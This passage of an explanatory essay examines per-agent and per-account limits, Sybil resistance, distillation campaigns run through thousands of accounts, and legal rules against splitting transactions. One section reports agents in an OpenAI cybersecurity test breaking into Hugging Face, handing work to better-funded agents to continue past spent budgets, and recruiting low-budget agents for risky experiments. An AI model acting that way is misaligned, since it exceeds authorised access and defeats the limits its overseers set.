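Some of Douceur's lessons carry over. A service cannot be sure how many principals it has just by watching accounts, so it needs some other source of information linking accounts to principals. The timing of checks also matters, because if a service checks a phone number only when an account opens, one phone may be able to open many accounts in succession. If existing agents can register new ones that each get an allowance, one agent's vouching is enough to add another allowance.

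The theorem is hardly an obstacle inside a single firm, because the firm's administrators can keep a register of the agents it launches. The difficulty arises between organisations, where a supplier sees only the accounts that another company presents.

### Moltbook

On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that attracted wide attention in early 2026, accounts far outnumbered their human owners. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the cloud security company Wiz, describes how its researchers, while browsing the site as ordinary users, found a key in its code that gave them access to the entire production database. The site advertised 1.5 million registered agents, but the database listed about 17,000 human owners, or roughly 88 agents for each. Anyone could register millions of agents with a simple loop because the site did not limit the rate of registration.

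People could also post as if they were agents. Fortune (2026) quoted Gal Nagli, Wiz's head of threat exposure, who concluded that the network "was largely humans operating fleets of bots". A few days later, a second Fortune article (2026) reported more than 1.6 million registered agents.

The distribution could be very uneven, even with an average of 88 agents per owner. If one person had registered a million of the 1.5 million agents, the other owners would have had an average of about 29 each. The 17,000 are also owner records, and some people may have had more than one.

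If Moltbook had allowed each agent ten posts a day, its 1.5 million agents could have published 15 million posts daily. A limit of ten posts a day per owner would have allowed 170,000. The company could have set a per-owner limit, since its database already linked agents to owners. Outsiders saw only the figure of 1.5 million agents, which masked heavy centralisation, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook*.

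Counting by owner would still have been vulnerable, because the database also exposed the access tokens of about 1.5 million agents, and anyone with a token could act as that agent. A stranger could have used up an owner's allowance or got the owner blocked. A limit on owners needs protection against stolen identities as well as fake ones.

### Reputation rules and false identities

A service that can't identify its users could instead give larger allowances to agents that others rate well, but false identities can rate one another. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) cites measurements of registries on three blockchains where AI agents can collect reviews. Between 59 and 91 percent of the reviewers, depending on the blockchain, appeared to belong to coordinated campaigns. The median cost of pushing an agent's score past a typical trust threshold was between about a quarter of a cent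 and 5.5 cents. The campaign figures are based on whether reviewers' accounts first received money from the same source, which can have innocent explanations, but the cost figures don't depend on that test.

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved which kinds of rule can resist such attacks. They treat a reputation system as a network, with an arrow from one member to another for each rating. As in the Bitcoin proof, a rule is symmetric if names make no difference, which here means that scores depend only on the pattern of arrows. PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages, is symmetric. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) summarises the result as showing that no symmetric rule is sybilproof, but some asymmetric rules are.

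Symmetric rules fail because an attacker can duplicate the network. Suppose a seller ranks below a competitor. The seller creates a false copy of the whole network, including every member and rating. The copy has the same structure as the original, so a symmetric rule must give the false competitor the same score as the real one. The seller controls the false competitor and so has an identity with the competitor's rank. A rule that gave everybody the same score would be immune but useless. According to *Network Economics*, a set of lecture slides (Loiseau, 2016), the impossibility holds even if the attacker can add only one identity.

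An asymmetric rule resists this copying because it scores members from the position of a particular member, such as a buyer deciding whom to trust. That buyer has a connection to the real competitor but not to the copy. One such rule, maximum flow, treats each rating as a pipe of limited width and scores members by how much trust can flow to them from the buyer. If the buyer trusts a friend up to 10, and the friend trusts an attacker up to 3, the attacker's score can't exceed 3 however many identities it creates.

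An attacker can still rise in the ranking by lowering others' scores. Suppose its score is 5 and a competitor's is 8, of which 5 flows through the attacker and 3 comes from elsewhere. If the attacker withdraws its trust, the competitor falls to 3, below the attacker. Loiseau's slides describe maximum flow as safe for scores but not for ranks. PathRank, which ranks members by their shortest path from the starting point, is safe for both. If a competitor's shortest path runs through the attacker, the competitor is already further from the starting point, so the attacker gains nothing by cutting the path.

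Under these rules, there is no single score that everyone can use. In *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets*, Traupman calls full personalisation a necessary condition for a sybilproof system. Newcomers also start with nothing, however honest they are.

A more serious problem for allowances is that each identity's score is bounded but the sum of the scores need not be. If the attacker above places 100 false identities behind its own, each can have a score of 3. A service that set every identity's allowance equal to its score would give them 300 in total. *MeritRank* (2022) makes the related argument that three mechanisms earlier work had called Sybil tolerant, including maximum flow, are still vulnerable.

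Reputation based on payments is harder to fake than reputation based on reviews, provided the payments go to somebody else. In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied 66 million payments through x402, a system that lets agents pay for online services. If buyers rank sellers by number of customers, a seller can create fake customers and pay itself through them, losing only the transaction fees. Anduin instead rates an unfamiliar seller using the choices of other customers of the sellers a buyer already uses. A fake customer has to spend real money at those sellers before its choices count. In simulated attacks on 813 buyers, pushing a seller up the rankings cost 20 percent of what those buyers spent, compared with 0.9 percent under a standard method that recommends whatever similar customers chose. The attack would still be worthwhile for an attacker who expected to earn more than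 it cost.

### AgentValve's limit on total exposure

AgentValve, which Zhang and colleagues designed for markets where agents pay one another over a blockchain and anyone may join, bounds the sum. Each agent trusts others up to a set amount of money. A payment goes through only if chains of trust from the buyer to the seller have enough free capacity, and AgentValve then reserves that capacity so that no other payment can use it. If the buyer reports a good result, the capacity becomes free again and the buyer's direct trust in the seller grows by the amount paid. A bad report destroys the reserved capacity. If the buyer doesn't report before a deadline, the capacity becomes free again but the buyer's trust in the seller doesn't grow.

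Any chain from an honest buyer to an attacker has to cross a link between an honest agent and an attacker, so the total capacity of those links limits how much honest buyers can have at risk at one time. If honest agents extend two links to an attacker's group, each with a capacity of 10, the limit is 20. The attacker can create thousands of identities that trust one another without limit, but honest buyers still can't have more than 20 at risk, even if nobody knows which identities belong together.

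To test this, the researchers built a network of 1,055 agents and 1,628 links from Ethereum transactions. They marked five regions of it as hostile and attached between 1 and 10,000 false identities to each. They compared AgentValve with two policies that set payments by the number or total value of good reviews, adjusted so that one false identity put the same amount at risk under every policy. With 10,000 identities, the review-based policies put 10,000 times as much at risk as with one, while the amount at risk under AgentValve did not change. It also stayed constant in an artificial network.

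This result follows from the proof, since the experiment kept the links between honest and hostile agents fixed and added every new identity behind them. It confirms that the design works as intended, but doesn't show how hard it is for an attacker to win more trust. A fraudster can serve customers well for a while, collect good reports and then cheat. Zhang and colleagues also point out that the limit applies to risk at any one moment, not to total losses over time. If buyers don't notice a fraud before the deadline, the fraudster can use the same capacity again.

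Douceur's conclusion also applies to AgentValve. The first links come from a set of agents called TrustRoots, which are assumed to be honest and act as the central authority. A new seller can get its first capacity by paying a non-refundable fee of the same amount, within a TrustRoot's budget. Because the fee is proportional to the capacity, an attacker gains nothing by splitting a sum among several false sellers.

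Hostile buyers can also reduce honest agents' ability to pay one another. They pay honest sellers to earn trust, send further payments along chains of honest agents, and then file bad reports to destroy the capacity on those chains. If a chain may have at most H links, each unit paid to honest agents can destroy up to H − 1 units of capacity between honest agents. In an artificial worst case, the capacity destroyed per unit paid rose from 1 with chains of two links to 15 with chains of sixteen. In the network built from Ethereum data it was lower, averaging 3.6 with a maximum of eight links and 3.1 with sixteen, because low-capacity links limited the payments. The attackers don't receive the capacity they destroy.

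Shorter chains would reduce the amplification but also block more honest payments. In the Ethereum network, only 13 percent of sampled payments went through when limited to a single chain of at most two links, compared with 50 percent when allowed up to eight chains of at most ten links. Another 44 percent could not have gone through with any setting, because the network had too little capacity between buyer and seller. Admitting a common payment on Ethereum costs 4 to 21 cents, while the median payment in Ramji and colleagues' data was one cent. AgentValve would therefore be better suited to larger purchases or to blockchains with lower fees.

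### Limits on each identity's influence

Other designs for agents limit the influence of each identity but not their combined influence. In *Deliberative Curation*, Johnson (2026) proposes a procedure for AI agents to jointly decide what to accept into a shared knowledge base. Agents with good records have more voting weight, and each newcomer starts with a small fixed weight, w_min. Johnson's lemma is that m false identities increase an attacker's influence by at most an amount proportional to m × w_min, unless those identities earn more weight with useful contributions.

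The lemma has the same form as N times c. If an established agent has a weight of 1 and a newcomer 0.01, then 2,001 newcomers can outvote twenty established agents. Johnson recognises that an attacker could create thousands of agents. His procedure also makes newcomers wait before they may review, which he calls a weak barrier against a patient attacker. His simulation could not test the lemma because nobody could add identities to its closed population of 100 agents.

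Johnson also caps the weight any single agent can earn, so that a few successful agents cannot dominate. An operator can avoid the cap by splitting its contributions among several agents so that each stays below it. These agents would pass every test of merit, since each would have a real record of useful work. Johnson therefore recommends measures outside the reputation system, including registration costs that fall on the operator and limits on how fast anyone can create identities.

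Even an accurate count of operators would not make the agents' votes independent. Johnson points out that agents running the same language model tend to make the same mistakes. If a hundred people each send one honest agent to review a claim and all the agents use the same model, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among a hundred separate reviewers. The redundancy that Douceur wanted to protect can therefore fail without an attacker.

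## Who divides the work: operators with many accounts, and agents that pool budgets

A per-agent limit can also fail without an attacker. Suppose the company with fifty purchasing agents, each allowed 50 dollars a day, expects to spend about 1,000 dollars a day on supplies but one day spends 2,000. Someone in the procurement department may have wanted something too expensive for one agent's allowance and started extra agents to buy it in pieces. An agent that had used up its allowance may have passed the rest of its shopping list to another agent that had money left. Or many categories may have needed supplies that day, and each agent bought only what its own category needed.

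The card statement would look much the same in all three cases, with forty or more payments of 50 dollars or less, but the company should respond differently to each. If the employee did it, the company can discipline the employee and look for other agents that person runs. If an agent passed on its work, responsibility lies with the people who gave it a budget and let it draw on other agents' budgets, since disciplining an agent achieves nothing. The company can then set the allowance per shopping list instead of per agent. If every agent bought what it was supposed to buy, nobody broke a rule. The mistake was setting fifty limits of 50 dollars, which together permit 2,500 dollars a day.

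### 24,000 accounts

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) is the most detailed public account of someone deliberately splitting activity across accounts on an AI service. In February the company accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting answers from its language model Claude to train their own models. AI developers routinely use this technique, called distillation, to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Anthropic objected because the laboratories were competitors, and because it doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad.

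According to Anthropic, the three laboratories had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, about four fifths of the total. Moonshot had over 3.4 million, and DeepSeek had over 150,000, about 1 percent of the total. That averages roughly 690 exchanges per account, which a programmer who uses Claude every day could plausibly reach within weeks.

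The accounts mainly got around a ban, not a quota. Anthropic's ban on Chinese laboratories applied to the whole organisation, but the service could only enforce it account by account, and an account that seemed to belong to someone else received an ordinary customer's allowance. Spreading the traffic also had more familiar advantages. DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronised requests, which Anthropic interpreted as an attempt to get more work through, improve reliability and avoid detection.

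The laboratories reached Claude through proxy services, which resell access to AI models. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at the same time and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. The reseller operated these accounts, and a laboratory was only one of the principals behind them. Linking the accounts to each other therefore identifies the reseller, but not necessarily the customers it serves.

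### Replies and later accusations

None of the three laboratories had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, noted that Anthropic had not announced a lawsuit and described a sceptical reaction online. Commentators pointed out that Anthropic had faced accusations over its own data collection, including a case about scraping Reddit. Lichtenberg added that the company agreed in 2025 to pay 1.5 billion dollars to authors who accused it of downloading their books to train its models.

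In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges since April (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). Alibaba did not answer a request for comment from the Chinese newspaper Global Times. The newspaper quoted Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at SenseTime, who called distillation a widely used technique and accused Anthropic of trying to hold back Chinese AI (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Anthropic added SenseTime to its list of accused laboratories in September.

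The dispute reached governments in July, when Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology policy director, accused Moonshot of building its Kimi K3 model by distilling Anthropic's Fable model (Quartz, 2026). Outside researchers said there was no evidence for this, as Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*. China's Ministry of Commerce also said the accusations lacked evidence, and called them a double standard because American companies had distilled Chinese models too (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, translated by Georgetown University's CSET).

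These replies mostly concern whether distillation is wrong and whether Chinese models owe their quality to it, and answering those questions wouldn't establish whether the accounts existed. A lab could have used thousands of false accounts and learned little from them, and a widely used technique can still involve fraud. However, the account figures come from Anthropic, which competes with these labs and supports export controls against China, and outsiders can't inspect its logs. Anthropic says that in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. The existence of large clusters of coordinated accounts seems well supported, but it is less certain which lab was behind each cluster and how many exchanges each had.

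By September, Anthropic was accusing seven laboratories. The table compares the figures in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) with those from February. Each figure is a minimum.

| Laboratory | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not accused | 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million (May to July) |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
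| Zhipu | not accused | 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | not accused | 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no figure |
| SenseTime | not accused | no figure |

The September figures add up to about 190 million, more than eleven times February's total. The totals cover different periods, and Anthropic had improved its detection, so the traffic may have grown much less. The figure for Alibaba rose from 29 million to 151 million within three months. The campaign may have accelerated in July, or Anthropic may have attributed more accounts to Alibaba as its investigation went on. The campaigns didn't stop after Anthropic exposed the first three.

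### How a service links accounts

Courts and regulators have legal tests of common control, but a service that must answer a request within seconds relies on statistical evidence. The evidence Anthropic describes includes shared payment methods, accounts that start and stop together, requests sent in a coordinated rhythm, and metadata, such as internet addresses, that recurs across supposedly unrelated accounts.

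The content of the requests can be just as revealing. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Any customer might write this, but when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill, the pattern is unlikely to be a coincidence.

This evidence shows that accounts belong together, but the service still has to work out who is behind them. Anthropic linked accounts to Moonshot using metadata that matched the public profiles of senior employees, and to MiniMax by comparing the timing of the traffic with the company's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during the MiniMax campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Ordinary customers also hurry to try new models, so this would be weak evidence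 by itself, but it adds some support when the accounts already share prompts and infrastructure.

Most of these signals also fit an honest fleet. The fifty purchasing agents openly run under common control. They use the same program, begin work at the same hour, pay with one company's money and send nearly identical requests from one office. The signals can't distinguish them from a campaign of fraudulent accounts unless the service also knows what it has permitted. A deceptive operator has a reason to vary payments, addresses and timing, and an honest company doesn't, so a test that doesn't allow for this will find honest fleets more easily than dishonest ones.

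### Why banning single accounts did little

Anthropic wrote of the proxy networks that "when one account is banned, a new one takes its place." Closing one account in a network of 20,000 removes 0.005 percent of its capacity. The operator loses the account's setup cost and any use it had left.

That loss discourages an operator only if bans come, on average, before the accounts have paid for themselves, which took about six days for the 2-dollar accounts in the earlier example of free requests. A service could make bans more effective by detecting accounts faster or making them more expensive to open. Anthropic tried both, and in February it announced stricter checks on the educational, security-research and start-up accounts that the networks had exploited most.

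Detection is slow when each account does little. According to Anthropic's September report, Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 accounts in one ten-day period, which is fewer than six requests per account per day. Xiaomi's 400,000 requests, spread over 1,500 accounts and twenty days, come to about thirteen per account per day. No limit on single accounts could have stopped either without also blocking ordinary users. Alibaba's accounts were busier. At the peak, about 3,500 accounts made nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or about 850 each. A per-account limit might have slowed that campaign, though Alibaba could presumably have added more accounts.

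Closing a whole cluster of accounts at once works better than closing them one by one, but it isn't always enough. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it linked to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious activity to an organisation and act against everything connected to it. It can also require the holder of a suspicious account to verify their identity, and closes the account if they don't.

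If Anthropic is right, two of the accused laboratories had arrangements that would be hard to reach even this way. MiniMax set up a reselling service through a shell company with no obvious link to it, so that it would handle other people's conversations with Claude. SenseTime bought records of conversations from data vendors, who had obtained them through intermediaries. The users in those conversations were real people using Claude for their own reasons, so even a well-enforced limit on SenseTime's accounts would not have counted any of that use.

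### When an agent passes on its work

An operator who opens 5,000 accounts evades the limit deliberately, but agents can produce a similar result without anyone having planned it. The best evidence comes from July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the incident for the research organisations METR and Redwood Research.

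OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in parallel, each with its own budget. The budgets varied, and some were large enough for an agent to run for many days. OpenAI kept the exact amounts confidential.

About ten hours into the agents' collaboration, one agent encountered a newer one that had the same task and a much larger remaining budget. The older agent reasoned that the newer one could "take over research" and gave it a file of findings and unfinished projects. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* adds that the older agent's budget was running low. The newer agent didn't have to repeat the work, and it went on to direct projects involving hundreds of other agents.

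This handover got around the limit on a single line of work without increasing the total that OpenAI had authorised, which was the sum of all the budgets. Someone who gives an agent a budget for a task may expect the attempt to end when the budget runs out, but here it continued on another agent's budget.

Handovers can also raise spending, because most agents don't use their full allowance. If the fifty purchasing agents spend an average of 20 dollars a day, the company gets used to a daily bill of 1,000 dollars. Once agents that have run out can pass orders to agents that haven't, the unused 1,500 dollars becomes available to the agents with the most to buy. The company's bill could then rise by 150 percent without any agent exceeding its limit.

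Wijk and colleagues also found that budgets affected which agents took risks. The agents' experiments could ruin the chances of whichever agent ran them. The successor repeatedly assigned long-running agents to find others with little budget left and persuade them to volunteer. A nearly spent budget limits what an agent can do, but it doesn't necessarily make the agent safe. These agents had less to lose, which made them useful to the group for risky experiments.

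Low budgets only partly explain why the recruiters could persuade other agents. One agent they persuaded had a very large remaining budget. It worried about forfeiting its own chance of success, but it already believed its task was probably lost. Another agent, near the end of its run, decided the risk to its own task was too great and abandoned the experiment it had prepared.

A large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. The investigators think an outside process, not their budgets, probably stopped them, because the agents had not mentioned a time when many of them would run out of budget at once.

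The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts, and they warn that these agents may have exaggerated how well coordinated the activity was. That doubt applies less to the handover, because the investigators quote what both agents wrote. But it is one handover in an unusual test, and it doesn't show how often agents elsewhere do the same.

The older agent seems to have done nothing a company would normally forbid in a handover, since a person who leaves a project is supposed to leave good notes for a better-resourced colleague. One researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in some cases, which might explain why they were so willing to help. A company that forbade handovers would therefore lose some useful behaviour, which it could keep by setting one allowance for the whole task,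 however many agents work on it.

### When nobody divides anything

The agents' total activity can be too large even if no agent passes on its work and no operator adds agents. For example, a shortage can prompt every purchasing agent to order at once. Similarly, thousands of researchers who each submit two papers can overwhelm arXiv's moderators despite its cap, without any of them doing anything wrong. Better detection would not help in these cases, because the service already knows who everyone is. Only a limit on the total would help, and the person who set the individual limits should have noticed that it was missing.

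When the agents belong to different principals, there may be no one dividing the work. Fifty companies might each send a supplier a reasonable number of requests, and the supplier would still have to turn some away. Looking for a hidden connection between them would waste the supplier's time and could lead it to accuse customers who have never heard of one another.

A company could get some evidence of which situation it is in by tightening the limit. If it cuts each purchasing agent's allowance from 50 dollars to 25 and total spending falls by nearly half, the agents were probably just buying what they needed. If the number of active agents doubles and spending stays the same, someone or something is dividing the work to fit the limit. The result is only suggestive, because a manager who needs the supplies may openly request more agents. The test still measures how much the limit affects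 total spending, which the company needs to know anyway.

### Wrong matches

A service that links accounts by inference will wrongly link some honest customers to other people's accounts. Suppose a service has a million accounts, 24,000 of them fraudulent, and uses a test that catches 95 percent of the fraudulent accounts and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. It would flag 22,800 fraudulent accounts and 9,760 honest ones, so about three in ten flagged accounts would be honest.

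Requiring two signals to agree helps a great deal if the signals are independent. With the same error rates for each, the service would flag 21,660 fraudulent accounts and only about 98 honest ones. But the signals often aren't independent. Members of a household share an internet connection and perhaps a bank card. Two hundred employees in one office may share an address, a company card, working hours and a set of standard prompts. For these customers, a second signal adds little because whatever caused the first match is likely to cause the second.

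Errors can also spread from one account to the next. If account A shares a payment card with B, and B shares an internet address with C, a simple rule will group all three although A and C have nothing in common. A student who uses a subscription her parents pay for in a university residence could connect her parents' account to those of several hundred other students, and one violator among them might then get the parents banned.

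Stolen credentials cause a different kind of error. Anthropic reported in September that proxy services often use credentials stolen from legitimate companies. Requests made with a stolen key do come from the network, so the match is correct, but banning the account would further harm the company whose key was stolen.

The harm from a wrong match depends on what the service does next. If it makes two flatmates share one allowance, they will be annoyed and can complain. If it closes both accounts, they may lose their work. A service can reasonably act on weak evidence when the consequence is mild and easy to reverse, but it should require much stronger evidence before banning anyone.

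*Google Antigravity and Gemini Neon* (Copes, 2026) describes a developer who posted a screenshot in late November 2026 showing that Google had disabled his entire account. Google told him that the account appeared to have been created or used with multiple other accounts to violate its policies, possibly by a bot, and that it might delete the account from October 2027. Some developers who had been using Gemini models through Antigravity, Google's programming agent, then feared that they could lose their email and photographs because of a mistake over a coding tool.

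Google restored the account the next day and called the suspension a "false positive". The developer had left the account unused for a while and then activated a free trial that someone gave him, and this combination triggered an automated fraud check. His use of Antigravity had nothing to do with it. Google's explanation differed from the notice, which had accused him of involvement with other accounts. Someone accused of this can only try to prove that the other accounts aren't theirs, without knowing which accounts they are.

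On 1 December Google rewrote Antigravity's terms so that a violation affects only the user's access to Antigravity, and the user can appeal to get it back. The day before, Google said it would normally warn users first. It also promised fewer wrongful suspensions and expanded verification by text message so that more people could unlock their accounts themselves. Google still forbids sharing and pooling accounts.

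Milder penalties probably do little to weaken deterrence against an operator with thousands of disposable accounts, because those accounts hold nothing the operator would miss. The threat of losing everything fell mostly on people with one real account that they had used for years. Text-message verification is also easier on ordinary users, since a person with one phone can pass the check in seconds, while an operator with 5,000 accounts needs access to many phone numbers.

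A customer who openly pays for two subscriptions is harder to classify. The two accounts may share a name, a card and an address, so they clearly belong to the same person and the customer has deceived no one. The second subscription evades a limit meant to cap how much each person uses, but not one that only sets how much each payment buys.

Providers have a reason to care about second accounts because subscriptions usually cost the same however much the customer uses. Suppose a plan costs 100 dollars a month, the average subscriber uses 60 dollars' worth of computing, and the limit allows up to 300. The provider earns 40 dollars on the average subscriber and loses 200 on one who reaches the limit. If that heavy user buys a second plan and exhausts it too, the loss doubles to 400 dollars. The provider can avoid this by charging heavy users per unit above the first plan's limit, or by selling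 a larger plan at a price that covers its cost. If it prefers to forbid second subscriptions, it should tell customers before they pay, since someone who used their own name and card on both accounts can reasonably assume the purchase is allowed.

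## How the law adds up transactions that were split

Long before anyone used AI agents, banks, commodity exchanges, ticket sellers and public authorities had to decide when several transactions count as one. Depending on the law, the test is whether a person intended to evade a rule, controlled accounts that together exceed a limit, or divided a purchase, for any reason, so that the parts escape a rule.

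### Cash deposits

US banks must report every cash transaction of more than 10,000 dollars to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. A customer could try to avoid the report by depositing 6,000 dollars in the morning and 5,000 in the afternoon. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Aggregation* rule, the bank must treat the two deposits as one if it knows they were made by or on behalf of the same person. It adds up deposits at all its US branches over one business day, and adds up withdrawals separately.

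The bank adds up one person's cash, whichever account it goes into and whoever deposits it. FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012) gives the example of two companies that have the same owner and address and constantly mix their money. If an employee of one deposits 6,000 dollars and an employee of the other deposits 5,000 on the same day, the bank should report 11,000. If the companies operated separately, the bank should report nothing. FinCEN tells banks to presume that separately incorporated companies are independent, even if they have the same owner, unless the bank's ordinary dealings with them show otherwise.

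The rule adds up transactions only within a single day, so a customer can stay below the 10,000-dollar threshold by spreading them over several days. A 1988 Treasury ruling, reprinted in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix A to Part 103*, describes a customer who came in every day and paid cash for 9,000 to 9,900 dollars' worth of cashier's checks, trying to use a different teller each time.

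A second law covers this customer. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* makes it a crime to divide transactions "for the purpose of evading" a report. Someone who deposits 9,000 dollars every Friday because that is what their shop took in isn't breaking this law. The law sets no time window, and it applies even if the customer uses several banks or earned the money legally. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the offender also breaks another federal law or the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than 100,000 dollars in a year.

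### Futures positions

A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) limits how many contracts a speculator may hold, so that nobody can corner a market. The limit for corn is 1,200 contracts, or six million bushels, as the delivery date approaches.

A trader could hold 1,200 contracts in each of several accounts. CFTC's *Aggregation of Positions* (2016) explains that the trader must add together the accounts whose trading they control, those in which they own 10 percent or more, and those of anyone with whom they have an express or implied agreement to act together.

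Suppose a trader has 700 corn contracts in her own account. She also owns 15 percent of a fund that someone else manages, which holds 400, and has an understanding with a friend who holds 300. Her total is 1,400, which is 200 over the limit of 1,200. The rule counts all 400 of the fund's contracts, not just her 15 percent share. If she also owned 8 percent of a second fund, its contracts would not count.

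The test of agreement matters when relatives or friends hold the accounts. In 1977 members of the Hunt family of Texas together held more than 20 million bushels of soybean futures, when the limit was three million per person. A federal appeals court ruled in 1979 that they had traded together and broken the limit.

The 10 percent threshold dates from 1979. The CFTC reasoned that a smaller stake in an account that somebody else trades gives the owner no real control over it. Investors objected that a passive owner with a larger stake has no control either. The CFTC kept the threshold, but owners above it can file a notice to keep the account's positions from being added to their own. They must show, among other things, that neither side knows the other's trading decisions and that each uses a separately developed trading system.

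Investors must also add up accounts that follow substantially identical trading strategies. Lawyers at Sidley illustrate this with two imaginary potato funds that are identical except that one is in the Cayman Islands. At the request of fund and futures industry groups, the CFTC's staff has suspended most enforcement of this part. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2025), staff will recommend action against investors who fail to add up such accounts only if they wilfully circumvent the limits, although the regulation itself has no intent requirement here.

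### Concert tickets

Ticket sellers set their own limits, often four or six tickets per customer for a concert. The Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act of 2016 makes it illegal to circumvent a technological control that a seller uses to enforce such a limit. Unlike the cash and futures rules, the Act does not require anyone to add up the tickets, because the offence is getting past the control.

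In August 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Key Investment Group, a Maryland ticket broker, along with affiliated companies and three executives. Ticketmaster checks whether purchases come from verifiable accounts with their own credit cards and internet addresses, and sometimes sends a code to the buyer's phone. The FTC alleges that the broker defeated these checks with false names, thousands of card numbers and a stock of phone numbers. The broker had more than 13,000 Ticketmaster accounts, including hundreds bought from strangers, according to the complaint as summarised in the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland's *Federal Trade Commission v. Key Investment Group LLC* (2026).

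The broker allegedly used 49 accounts to buy 273 tickets to one Taylor Swift concert with a limit of six. Those accounts could have bought 294 within the limit, so nearly all of them must have bought close to the maximum. It allegedly used 277 accounts to buy 1,530 tickets to a Bruce Springsteen concert with a limit of four. Those accounts could have bought only 1,108 within the limit, so some must have exceeded it individually.

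The FTC's announcement says the broker bought at least 379,776 tickets in just over a year, for nearly $57 million. The court's opinion puts the number at more than 107,265 between November 2022 and December 2023. Neither document explains the difference.

The broker asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it had used no bots (automated buying programs) and that the BOTS Act applies only to people who do. In April 2026 the judge refused. The Act's operative text refers to "any person" and never mentions bots, and the senator who drafted it told the court that she had not meant to cover only bots. The broker also argued that Ticketmaster tolerated and even encouraged its purchases. The judge replied that the Act applies regardless of how strictly a seller enforces its own policies, and left the factual questions for later in the case. Courts assume at this stage that the allegations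 are true, so the ruling did not decide whether the broker broke the law.

The broker is also challenging the Act's constitutionality in a separate case. The FTC failed to get that case dismissed on the ground of government immunity (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Must Face Ticketers' Challenge To Its BOTS Act Case*). In May it asked the judge to reconsider (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Says BOTS Act Case Judge Overlooked Its Dismissal Arg*).

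Enforcement has since widened. In July a Georgia broker agreed to pay $300,000 to settle similar allegations (Sicurella, 2026, *Georgia firm faces FTC fine for reselling tickets to Megan Moroney, Metallica*). In October the Justice Department sued REPS & Co, a San Diego broker, alleging that it used thousands of accounts to buy 18.5 million tickets to more than 83,000 events, an average of about 220 per event (ROMBO Magazine, 2026, *Justice Department Sues San Diego Ticket Broker Over 18.5 Million Tickets*).

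Houghton (2026) reported in September, in *Ticketmaster Must Face FTC Ticket Resale Lawsuit Judge Rules*, that Ticketmaster itself must face an FTC lawsuit alleging that it enabled scalpers and profited from them. If the FTC is right, Ticketmaster gained when brokers evaded the limits it had set. An AI service that earns money from every extra account may also gain when users evade its limits.

### Public contracts

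Public authorities in the European Union must advertise their larger contracts across the Union, so that firms from every member state can compete. In 2026 and 2027 the threshold for goods and most services is 216,000 euros for a local authority and 140,000 euros for a central one. An official who prefers a familiar supplier could avoid advertising by dividing a large contract into several that fall below the threshold.

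Under Article 5(3) of Directive 2014/24/EU, a public authority may not choose a method of estimating a contract's value with the intention of avoiding the directive. Whatever its motive, it also may not subdivide a purchase "with the effect of preventing it from falling within the scope" of the directive, unless objective reasons justify the division.

Suppose a town buys 300,000 euros' worth of office furniture in five orders of 60,000 euros. Each order is below the 216,000-euro threshold, but together they exceed it, so the town must advertise the whole purchase. This applies whether an official split the purchase to avoid competition or five departments ordered at different times. For regular purchases, the town must also add up a year's worth of similar contracts under the directive.

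The town doesn't have to count orders from parts of it that buy independently. If two of the five orders came from schools that are responsible for their own purchasing, the town would count only the other three, or 180,000 euros, and would not have to advertise. Under the directive's preamble, a school counts as independent only if it makes its own buying decisions, has its own budget line, concludes the contract itself and pays for it from its own budget. An authority doesn't meet this test just by decentralising its purchasing.

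Deciding which orders form one purchase is harder. In *Commission v Germany* (2012), a town had commissioned architects' services for the renovation of its municipal hall in stages, for budgetary reasons. The EU's Court of Justice treated the stages as one contract because they served a single economic and technical function. Under that test, desks and chairs for the same offices would probably count as one purchase, while desks and road salt would not.

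### Intent, control and effect

| Law | Threshold | What counts together | What triggers the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| US same-day cash rule | More than 10,000 dollars | Cash moved by or for one person in one business day | The bank's knowledge that it is the same person |
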